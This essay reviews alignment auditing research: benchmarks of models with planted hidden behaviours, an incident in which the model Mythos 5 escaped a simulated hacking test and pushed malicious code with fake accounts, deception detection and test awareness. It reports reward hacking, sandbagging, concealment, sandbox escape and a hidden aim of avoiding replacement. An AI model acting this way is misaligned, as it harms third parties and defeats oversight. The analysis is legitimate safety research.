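People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers built AI agents to do the auditing. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) turned this kind of test into a public benchmark. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations and in others with documents that described it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess.

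The auditing agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if another AI judged that any of the ten was right. The agent tried each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Some of the results were:

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
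| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the agent gives the model raw text to continue instead of a chat message. This worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, succeeding up to 86.6 per cent of the time. So part of the winning tool's success came from matching the way the behaviour had been trained into the models. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

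Tools that read or alter a model's internals helped the agent with some of the easier models and slightly hindered it with the harder ones. On one version of a model that opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the agent's successes from 1 to 8 out of 16 runs, while two of the prompting tools reached 15. Honesty steering hindered the agent because it made models report faults they didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

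An interpretability researcher could fairly blame the agent for some of this. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of competitive programming, a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The tools might rank differently with a better auditor.

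The ranking has changed from game to game. The winning side in Anthropic's game used interpretability tools, and these tools also did better than prompting against sandbagging, but they lost to prompting in AuditBench. AuditBench also has no innocent models and does not penalize wrong guesses. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include innocent models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three saboteurs and accused neither of two harmless models, but nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

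### Are planted behaviours like natural ones?

These results are useful to a developer only if planted behaviours resemble the ones that arise by accident. Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models with about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. If the tools measured only a quirk's strength, they should have done about equally well on all these models.

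The most realistic method of giving a model a quirk mixed it into the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards, and this often made the quirk among the hardest to find. Quirks were also harder to find when a model had learned them from another model's answers. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the quirk 41.1 per cent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 per cent of the time in models that had learned it from another model. The best results generally required comparing the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which a developer auditing a new commercial model may not have.

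This suggests that the games make interpretability look too good. But Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found a bias in the other direction. Training a model hard on one odd behaviour can damage it in other ways, so that it repeats itself or stops explaining its answers. In 19 models with planted quirks, a simple tool that translates a model's activations into likely next words worked better on the less damaged models. A poor score for that tool may therefore be partly due to this damage. Wang and colleagues also note that Anthropic's game and AuditBench reported only how reliably the planted behaviour appeared, not how much else had changed.

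A model built to test auditing methods may not clearly show the behaviour that auditors are meant to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a check of 13 AuditBench models built on a smaller open model, Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts, and much more often than the original Qwen. Only seven passed, so if an auditor found nothing in one of the other six, there may have been little to find.

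The games still have some value, but a method should have to succeed on models made in many different ways before anyone draws conclusions about it. The evidence so far doesn't support a general ranking of the methods.

### Two companies test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most tests, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions over a user's conflicting ones. In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more of them and made more mistakes.

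The exercise showed that competitors can examine each other's products and publish unflattering results about their own. But it compared models rather than approaches to alignment, and each company used its own tests. Both companies also worked within the same tradition, mainly studying how the models behaved from the outside. If they had disagreed about a model's hidden aims, nothing in the exercise could have shown who was right.

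### One incident, two investigations

A year later, AISI and Anthropic had to explain the same bad behaviour. AISI was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says such tests ran with open internet access and some safety filters off. Mythos 5 left the simulation and attacked a real software project, submitting malicious code and creating fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

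During the attack, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during its long task, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person, and let the model continue with simulated tools. They also asked it directly whether an attack would do harm.

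After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would hurt a real person, but even with 16 additions it attacked every time. When the investigators added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the other six models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

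Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and the other six models in 0 to 8 per cent.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers the original test, in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic examined the main transcript in depth and the other eight more briefly. Anthropic and AISI published separately but shared transcripts and discussed their findings. AISI is also giving METR, an evaluation group, access for an independent review.

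AISI and Anthropic agree about a good deal. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. AISI's investigators think the model engaged in a kind of motivated reasoning, and they say Anthropic found a similar bias when it investigated an incident of its own. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that a project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the clearly invalid arguments that AISI found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated.

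XenoSpectrum reports that the two groups disagree about whether newer Claude models behaved better because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. AISI's investigators say they can't tell which it is. Sharing more transcripts may not help, since both explanations predict well-behaved transcripts.

### What did the model intend?

The maintainer in this incident was real, but nobody knows what Mythos 5 believed about that. The model may have failed to use what it knew while it was busy with the task, or its stated belief may have been a pretext. AISI's evidence consists of the model's actions, its written reasoning and its answers to questions, and the last two are the model's own account.

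Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind discussed this problem in a 2025 paper on evaluating deception detectors. To test a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label deceptive or honest. A false statement may be a mistake, and it counts as deceptive only if the model believes it is false and makes it to mislead somebody. The label therefore depends on what the model believes and is trying to do.

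The usual ways of getting examples of deception all leave room for doubt. A model that lies because researchers told it to may just be following instructions or playing a part. A model they trained to lie may have learned a habit without any intention to deceive. Spontaneous cases are more realistic but harder to interpret. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda considered several ways around the problem and concluded that these were valuable but probably not sufficient on their own.

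This affects the camps unequally. An oversight team only has to stop harmful actions, and people can usually agree that submitting malicious code to a stranger's project is harmful. An interpretability team that claims to detect deception needs the missing labels to prove it. A test that scored both teams on stopped attacks would be fair to oversight but would ignore the main thing interpretability is supposed to add, a warning before the model acts.

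### Tests that models recognise

UK AISI points out that it is harder to test whether a model will misbehave than to test what it can do. One reason is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. Suppose that it never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise misbehaves at a rate r. If it recognises a fraction t of tests, researchers will observe the rate

$$r_{\text{obs}}=(1-t)\,r$$

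An observed rate of 1 per cent could mean a true rate of 1 per cent in a model that never recognises a test, or a true rate of 10 per cent in a model that recognises nine tests in ten.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for such suspicions in the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, whereas the newer Claude models, which attacked less, considered it much more often. But suspicion can also raise the attack rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tools were returning made-up results. If it attacked because it thought nothing was real, its attack rate of 32 per cent may be too high. The researchers point out that its attacks still broke the rules of the task.

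Researchers can count such statements only if the model writes its suspicions down. An interpretability method that measured the suspicion directly would help, as in Anthropic's earlier attempt to subtract it from a model's activations. But to check that method, researchers would need to know when the model actually suspected a test.

### Scores that follow ability

Alignment scores can also change simply because models become more capable. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues compared many models' results on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Several safety scores correlated strongly with ability, so a company could appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model.

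In AISI's scenarios, a model could look safe because it was too weak to carry out an attack. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code, but judging by its reasoning, it usually stopped because of practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. Claude Opus 5 attacked in 1 per cent of runs and otherwise mostly stopped because it judged the attack harmful or out of bounds. The two models' scores are almost the same, but a more capable successor to GPT-5.5 might get past the obstacles, and OpenAI's later models did attack more often.

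Auditing games deal with this problem fairly well, because they test different tools on the same models with the same auditor. Researchers could compare oversight methods in the same way. This takes extra work, but they don't have to settle what a model intends first.

### The system that doesn't exist yet

Researchers also have different expectations about the more capable systems they ultimately care about. According to Arb Research, people who improve models by adjusting their outputs assume, roughly, that progress will be smooth and that models won't be skilled deceivers from the start. Researchers in AI control, who design safeguards for models they don't trust, start by assuming that the model is actively trying to get round those safeguards. A good result with a cooperative model is therefore much stronger evidence to the first group than to the second.

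Game designers can imitate some features of future systems. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to underperform without reasoning about it in writing, because future models may not need written reasoning to decide when to cheat. They admit that this assumption is probably too pessimistic for present models. But nobody knows whether an imitation is close enough, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of models.

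### One result, two readings

Researchers can agree completely about a measurement and still disagree about what it means. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, trace many such disputes to two views of intelligence. Realists think it is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a context, with no common scale. (This is a view about intelligence, and a scientific pluralist could hold either.)

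Their main example is scaling laws, the regular improvement of AI models as developers add data and computing power. Realists see this improvement as convergence on general intelligence, while pluralists see it as improvement on particular benchmarks. When a model fails at something, realists tend to expect more data or better engineering to fix it, and pluralists are more likely to see a fundamental mismatch.

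A formula by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter makes the disagreement more precise. They define the intelligence of an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} w_\mu V_\mu^\pi$$

Here V is how well the agent does in an environment μ, and w is that environment's weight. Suppose one system scores 90 at coding and 30 at social judgement, and another scores 50 and 60. With equal weights, the first leads by 60 to 55. If social judgement gets three-quarters of the weight, the second leads by 57.5 to 45. Realists believe that some weighting is correct, but pluralists think any weighting reflects the interests of whoever chose it, so they don't accept the total as a measurement of anything.

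The same difference can affect how people read AISI's results. A realist might take the rise in attacks from weaker to stronger OpenAI models as a warning about capable AI in general. A pluralist might say that the rise concerns hacking challenges and that other kinds of work need their own tests. Järviniemi and colleagues say they have no evidence about how far their findings extend beyond such challenges. Researchers could test the two readings by giving the same models long tasks in another field, such as accounting. Both sides would first predict whether the models that break the rules in hacking challenges will also break them in the other field. Oldenburg and colleagues would probably welcome this, since they hope that stating assumptions will separate factual disagreements from philosophical ones.

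### Forecasters who hardly moved

The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk in 2023 and published the results in 2024. It brought together 11 experts worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing, and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds.

Among worried participants, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end. Among sceptics, it rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. One of the best questions they found was whether evaluators would discover before 2030 that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off. The organisers calculated that learning the answer to one of the leading questions would, on average, close the gap by only about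 one percentage point.

Bayes' rule shows why one test does so little to settle the disagreement. If a result is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, somebody who starts by putting the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent should move to about 71 per cent, while a sceptic who starts at 0.12 per cent should move to about 1.2 per cent. Both have responded correctly, but they are now further apart in percentage points. To raise the sceptic to 20 per cent, the result would have to be about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

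The groups expected fairly similar things in the short term but disagreed about what would follow over the rest of the century and how much evidence an unusual claim needs, so their dispute was more than a misunderstanding. They were much closer on the broader risk of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or well-being. The median sceptic put the probability at 30 per cent and the median worried participant at 40 per cent.

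The collaboration was about how dangerous AI is. A similar one about alignment methods might go better, because two people with very different estimates of the danger can still agree on which of two probes detects more sandbagging models. But they may disagree about whether a method that detects 90 per cent of them is good enough to rely on.

### What could a theory of agency predict?

None of these tests has involved a prediction by a theorist of agency. This isn't surprising, since a theorem about ideal agents doesn't imply that a probe will find a fondness for Italian food planted in a model. To take part, theorists would have to predict how trained models will change as they become more capable.

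John Wentworth has objected to Elliott Thornley's design on the grounds that a capable agent might fill in its missing preference about when it is switched off. This objection could supply a testable prediction. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and found that a single scale of value fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. The result doesn't clearly support Wentworth, because the models had to choose one outcome from each pair and could not report having no preference.

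A small bonus can show whether a model values two options exactly equally or has no preference between them. Suppose a model chooses early and late shutdown equally often. If it values them exactly equally, adding a small bonus to late shutdown should make it choose late shutdown nearly always. If it has no preference between them, it should still choose each about half the time. Researchers could train a model as Thornley proposes, check that it ignores small bonuses, train it further on unrelated work until it is much more capable, and then check again. Thornley would hope that the model still ignores small bonuses, while Wentworth should expect that to change sooner or later.

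The words "sooner or later" make the claim hard to refute. If nothing changed, Wentworth could say that the model wasn't capable enough yet, so he would have to name a level of ability in advance. Interpretability researchers could take part by predicting from the model's activations whether the preference was forming before it appeared in any choice. The predictions would be checked against the model's later choices, which doesn't require anyone to know what the model intended.

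AISI found that Mythos 5 would condemn an attack when asked about it but carry it out when working, and that it became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as the task went on. A useful theory of goals should predict which of the two tendencies will prevail as tasks get longer or models get stronger. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's alignment training may have worked less well for long, difficult tasks than for direct questions, but they don't have the information about its training needed to check this.

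### Missing in principle, or not yet built?

Pessimists can argue that no shared test will ever decide between the camps. Nobody can safely test an AI that could defeat its overseers, and the camps disagree about how much can be learned about such an AI by testing weaker ones. A model also may not always have a definite intention for a detector to find.

However, many of the failures described above have ordinary causes. Researchers left out innocent models, planted behaviours in only one or two ways, or used an auditor that ignored good clues. Later researchers noticed these faults within months and showed how to correct some of them. The sandbagging game took 240 person-hours of auditing, far less work than an experiment in particle physics. Nobody seems to have published a game in which leading members of all three camps were asked to agree on the rules and state their predictions beforehand,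 so it would be premature to say that such a test can't work.

I think the pessimists are right that nobody can run the final test, but they may be wrong about how much people can learn before then. Every new model gives the camps a small chance to check whether results carry over to more capable systems. Before a release, each camp could use the existing models to predict how well its method would work on the new one, and an outside group could plant the behaviours and keep the answers secret. A method would be hard to trust across a larger gap if its camp's predictions failed from one model to the next. Repeated correct predictions would justify some trust, though the method could still fail on the first model able to fool the people running the test.

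## What should be funded or relied on before the rivals are settled?

Chemists argued about the formula of water for about fifty years, and the delay did little harm. But AI companies release new models several times a year, and each time they rely on some belief about which safety methods work. Better shared tests would reduce the disagreement, but probably not end it before the next release. Holding a model back is also a decision, and if the model was safe, people lose the benefit of using it.

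Funders mostly decide which approaches to pursue, while developers decide which to rely on. If a funder supports a method that turns out to be worthless, it wastes some money and a few people's time, but a developer that relies on the method may discover that it doesn't work only when a released model does harm. So it can be reasonable to fund an approach that no company should rely on yet.

### Forecasting with many climate models

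Climate scientists are in a similar position. Governments want to know how hot the world will get under conditions nobody has measured, and they have to plan power stations and sea walls before they know the answer.

A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Most clouds are smaller than a box, so modellers approximate them, and different groups use different approximations. Scientists run many models, together called a multi-model ensemble, with the same assumptions about future emissions and compare the results. The ensemble behind the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is called CMIP6.

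Many climate models share code, so they shouldn't be counted as independent votes. The Australian model ACCESS-CM2, for example, uses the same atmospheric component as Britain's HadGEM3 models, as *ClimateSet* (2023) notes. In *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2023) traced the ancestry of 167 models. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), the models fall into 14 families, and the three largest account for about 70 per cent of CMIP6, up from 52 per cent of the previous ensemble.

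Suppose six related models predict 5°C of warming and four unrelated ones predict 3°C. The plain average is 4.2°C. Counting the six as one model lowers it to 3.4°C. More generally, if the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then n models reduce the error of the average only as much as this number of independent ones would:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With 50 models and a correlation of 0.2, that is fewer than five.

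In practice, related climate models don't always give similar results. All six CMIP6 models descended from the Hadley Centre's atmospheric model respond strongly to carbon dioxide, but the two largest families each produce a wide range of results, partly because groups adjust shared code differently. Giving less weight to models with many relatives lowered the ensemble's average climate sensitivity by about 0.25°C.

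### When some models ran too hot

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. In the ensemble before CMIP6, it ranged from 2.1 to 4.6°C, close to what other evidence suggested, so treating all the models equally did little harm. The range was much wider in CMIP6. In *#NotAllModels*, the climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2021) counted 50 models, with 23 in the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and 8 above 5°C.

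Most of those eight came from highly respected groups and reproduced today's climate very well. The evidence against them came from earlier periods. High-sensitivity models reproduced historical warming poorly, and those that researchers tested on the last ice age also simulated it poorly, according to Carbon Brief's *How climate scientists should handle ‘hot models’* (2022).

The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report therefore stopped treating the models equally when it projected global temperature. The IPCC's *Technical Summary* describes this as the first of its reports to combine projections consistently with observed warming and a separate assessment of sensitivity. The IPCC's *Future Global Climate* explains the method. Three studies had adjusted the CMIP6 projections to fit past warming, and the IPCC averaged their results. It then averaged those, half and half, with the output of a much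 simpler model, called an emulator, whose settings came from

$$\text{ECS}=\frac{F}{\lambda},\qquad \text{TCR}=\frac{F}{\lambda+\kappa}$$

ECS is the sensitivity just described. TCR is the warming by the time carbon dioxide, rising by 1 per cent a year, has doubled. F is the extra heating from the doubling, about 4 watts per square metre. λ is the extra heat the Earth loses to space for each degree of warming, and κ is the heat the oceans take up per degree. The IPCC's best estimates, 3°C for ECS and 1.8°C for TCR, give λ = 1.33 and κ = 0.89.

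The result for an intermediate emissions scenario was 2.7°C above the late nineteenth century by 2081–2100, with a very likely range of 2.1 to 3.5°C. For very high emissions it was 4.4°C, with a very likely range of 3.3 to 5.7°C. The assessed warming in 2100 is 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the models, depending on the scenario, according to calculations in a Carbon Brief guest article. This amounts to 15 to 29 per cent less warming from now on.

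The IPCC didn't correct for shared code. In the previous ensemble, counting models that shared an atmosphere or ocean component as a single model had changed projected warming by much less than 0.1°C, though it had substantially changed how closely the models agreed about El Niño. Nobody had yet done the same analysis for its successor, CMIP6.

The IPCC also kept the hot models. It judged their rates of warming very unlikely but said they "cannot be excluded", and it used these models to study what a low-probability disaster would look like. They also contributed to maps of the world at 2°C or 4°C of warming, which don't depend on how soon a model reaches that temperature. *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in Nature, urged other researchers to weight models too. Dropping every model whose TCR is outside the likely range is simple, but it discards 40 per cent of them. *Bayesian weighting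 of climate models based on climate sensitivity* recommends giving the hot models less weight instead, to keep what they get right.

Weighting can also go wrong. The previous IPCC report selected models for their record on Arctic sea ice, and later work showed that chance variation had affected the selection. At least one hot model was developed with the historical temperature trend as a target, so its good match with that trend is only weak evidence that its forecasts are accurate. The IPCC concludes that no universal method of weighting exists and that experts still have to use judgement. For most quantities other than temperature, it treats the range covering the middle 90 per cent of models as only about 66 per cent likely to contain the true value, because the models may all have left something out.

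### Where the comparison with AI fails

Researchers can average climate models' results because the models all produce a temperature, but nobody can average a probe's reading, a debate judge's verdict and a theorem. Climate modellers also share most of their physics, and they can check it against the warming recorded since 1850 and traces of ice ages. Alignment researchers have no record of earlier AIs more capable than people.

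Unlike the atmosphere, an AI may change its behaviour because somebody is measuring it. Warming also takes decades, so governments have some time to correct a bad forecast, while a company could give a new model access to its servers in an afternoon.

The counterpart to the hot models in alignment is the set of forecasts from MIRI and others that present methods will end in catastrophe. A developer could treat these forecasts as the IPCC treats hot models, by planning for them without assuming that they are right. But climate scientists gave the hot models less weight because those models had failed checks against the past climate, and nobody has a similar check that would justify giving less weight to the forecasts of catastrophe.

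The habit of checking whether evidence has a common source carries over better to AI safety. The 56 test models in AuditBench all descend from one Llama model, so a tool that finds hidden behaviour in all of them has passed a narrower test than if the models were unrelated. A company that adds up its safety evidence should check which methods share training data, base models or an assumption about how networks represent concepts.

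### Who works on what, and who pays

Arb Research has estimated how many people work on some of the main agendas, counted as full-time staff in 2025:

| Agenda | Estimated staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting a model's outputs through training and prompting | over 500 |
| Full reverse-engineering | 100–200 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge or habits | 10–50 |
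| Keeping an agent's goals stable when it modifies itself | 1–10 |

These are rough guesses, and the list is too incomplete to turn into percentages of the field, but the largest group is at least fifty times the size of the smallest and belongs to none of the three camps. Its members mostly work on teams that turn a raw model into a product, and most of the industry pays for this work. A debate about how to divide people between interpretability, oversight and the theory of agency therefore leaves out the approach companies already rely on most.

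A few organisations have a lot of influence over the rest. Arb Research estimates that safety staff make up less than 5 per cent of the workforce at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1 per cent at one, but these companies control the most capable models and the computers needed to study them. Outside the companies, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* identifies Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as the largest philanthropic funder. Open Philanthropy also paid for Arb Research's review.

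Britain's AISI set up the Alignment Project in July 2025, partly to bring in other people. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, from February 2026, reports that the grants went to projects in eight countries. Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and recipients can also get advice from AISI's researchers and computing time.

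Some of these projects are unlike anything in the three camps. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI, including to the question of what a system should remember and forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

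OpenAI has given £5.6 million of the project's £27 million, about a fifth, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also partners. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the grants, and the companies' involvement doesn't show that they influenced the choice. But AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. A funder trying to avoid correlated failures would also ask whether a proposal depends on the same assumptions as work that others already fund.

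### Should funders back stranger ideas?

In 2026 some effective altruists argued for going much further. Money for AI safety was growing quickly, they said, so the main danger had become overlooking good projects that look odd to grantmakers, rather than wasting money on bad ones. They wanted funders to support people with different ideas of what alignment is, including those who hope to train an AI to care about people instead of constraining what it does. In practice, funders would give several people small budgets to spend on their own judgement, set the standards for each project when its grant starts, and review it after six to twelve months.

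One objection is that diversity can protect weak work. If a critic says a project has produced nothing, its supporters can reply that the critic is using the wrong worldview's standards. Setting the standards at the start would help, provided that a project can fail them. The proposal weakens this safeguard by also rewarding unexpected value, which is easy to find in almost any project afterwards.

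Alignment methods based on different worldviews may still fail in the same way. An AI trained to care about people could stop doing so in new situations, just as one trained to follow rules could stop following them, so funding both is less of a hedge than it appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about its own subject, that endorsing plurality in general means very little until someone specifies which kind.

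Small, short grants still seem worth trying, because failure costs little and current funders hold many of the same views. At least one reviewer should be someone who expects the approach to fail.

### When does dissent do harm?

Tolerating dissent can itself do damage. The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued this in a 2015 paper about climate scepticism. They proposed that dissent harms the growth of knowledge when four conditions hold together:

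- Wrongly rejecting the disputed claim would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- It tries harder to avoid risks to producers, such as needless regulation, than risks to the public.
- These two kinds of risk fall mostly on different people.

Campaigns against climate science often fit this description. Scientists had to keep answering the same bad arguments, and some faced threats, which gave others a reason to avoid the subject or soften their conclusions.

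But the boundary is hard to draw. The slower warming between 1998 and 2012 supported both a misleading campaign and some useful research. Sceptics emphasised the slowdown, often measuring from 1998, an exceptionally hot year, though it was also reasonable to study. Later data showed more warming over the period than earlier estimates had, and the IPCC now has very high confidence that the slowdown was temporary.

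Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, doubt that anyone can reliably identify harmful dissent with criteria like these, and they worry that trying to will discourage legitimate critics. That worry is stronger in alignment, where there is no consensus and there are few established standards. A company could easily call its critics irresponsible for not following standards it had written itself.

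The conditions about risk are still useful, especially for judging claims that a system is safe. A developer who releases a dangerous model gets much of the profit, while the public bears much of the harm. Wrongly objecting to a release can also do damage, by delaying a useful product or drawing attention away from a real problem, but a delay is usually reversible. So it makes sense to ask for stronger evidence from those who say a powerful model is safe than from those who want to wait.

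Different people can decide what to pursue and what to rely on. It is better for many funders to decide what to pursue, since one funder's blind spot then does less harm. Someone whose salary and bonus don't depend on a model's release should have the power to block it. That person should hear from critics in every camp, as Longino would want, without giving every critic a veto.

### Rules for evidence

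Standards that the camps agreed on beforehand would make these judgements easier. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, proposes eight principles:

1. Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models, with documented exceptions for dangerous information.
2. Report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.
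3. Match the strength of a claim to its evidence.
4. Have at least one independent, hostile team try to replicate any major safety claim.
5. Maintain datasets and models so that others can use them.
6. Publish critics' reports alongside the original research, and reward people who find flaws.
7. Keep an up-to-date register of what remains uncertain.
8. Label speculation, and appoint people to argue the opposite case.

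Reviewers would score each principle from 0 to 2. Navaie says a good score only makes the research easier to check and doesn't certify an AI system as safe.

In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations substantively and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. With only ten papers in the sample, the true share that cite such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Navaie coded all ten papers alone, so the coding had no independent check, although a larger study with a second coder is under way.

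Hostile replication is the most valuable of the eight principles. It would give members of one camp a reason, and perhaps funding, to examine another camp's best result. The sample covered training from human feedback, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, interpretability and robustness, but included no papers on the theory of agency. The principle could also apply to such papers if the hostile team challenged a theorem's assumptions, which are usually more doubtful than its proof.

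Some of the rules would burden early research. Fewer people would try half-formed ideas if doing so meant commissioning a hostile replication. Navaie partly allows for this by sorting claims into tiers and, for example, requiring tamper-proof records only for third-tier claims. It would be simpler to apply the full code whenever a company wants to rely on a result, and a light version to everything else.

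The code is weakest on how much evidence is enough. Navaie wants people to treat any chance of catastrophe as unacceptable until they have analysed it exhaustively, but also accepts that no finite set of tests can cover everything a general-purpose AI might do. A standard statistical rule shows how demanding even a modest target is. If n independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about

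$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Showing that a model fails less than once in a thousand times takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. These trials would prove little if the model could distinguish tests from real use. Developers will therefore have to decide with less evidence than the code would ideally require.

### A worked decision: two tests disagree

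In the earlier example, an AI runs a company's servers and may secretly want to avoid being replaced. The interpretability team's probe has found nothing, but the oversight team's second model has raised an alarm. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose that before either test the company put the chance of a hidden aim at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. The probe finds such an aim 70 per cent of the time when it exists and wrongly reports one in 10 per cent of harmless models. The second model raises an alarm about 80 per cent of models with the aim and 20 per cent of harmless ones. If the two tests make their mistakes independently, the new odds are

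$$\frac{1}{9}\times\frac{0.3}{0.9}\times\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx0.148$$

which is a probability of 13 per cent. The two results have nearly cancelled out. But the answer depends on error rates that each camp would dispute:

| Probe finds a real aim | Second model wrongly raises an alarm | Chance of a hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 13% |
| 30% | 20% | 26% |
| 70% | 60% | 5% |
| 30% | 60% | 10% |

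The funder doesn't need to choose between the two methods. Their disagreement is a sign that they don't make all the same mistakes, which is a reason to keep funding both. Extra money would be best spent on measuring the disputed error rates, with an outside group in charge. Beforehand, the funder would ask each team what result would persuade it to drop or change its method. A small grant could also go to a theorist who thinks neither team has properly defined a hidden aim, on condition that the theorist proposes something either team could measure.

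**The researcher** can go on believing in the probe but has to help test it. The outside group would plant the aim in 20 copies of the model by several different methods, train another 20 copies on something harmless, and not tell the teams which are which. A probe that finds 70 per cent of such aims has less than a 2 per cent chance of finding fewer than 10 of the 20, and one that finds only 30 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of finding 10 or more. So 20 copies are enough to tell these two probes apart, though planted aims may be easier or harder to find than one that arose by accident. Each team would then try to refute the other's result, and both would publish the outcome either way.

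**The developer** has to decide before those results arrive. Let G be the benefit of leaving a harmless model in full control of the servers, and L the loss if the model has the hidden aim. Full control is worthwhile only if the chance of the aim is below

$$\frac{G}{G+L}$$

If the loss would be 100 times the benefit, the limit is about 1 per cent. Every row of the table is above that, so the company should take full control away from the model whichever team is right. It could let the model draft changes for engineers to approve, and keep it out of any work on its own replacement. If that preserves half the benefit and reduces the possible loss to twice the original benefit, the limit rises to 20 per cent, and the arrangement is acceptable in three of the four rows. A company that considers the 26 per cent row realistic should switch the model off until the tests are finished.

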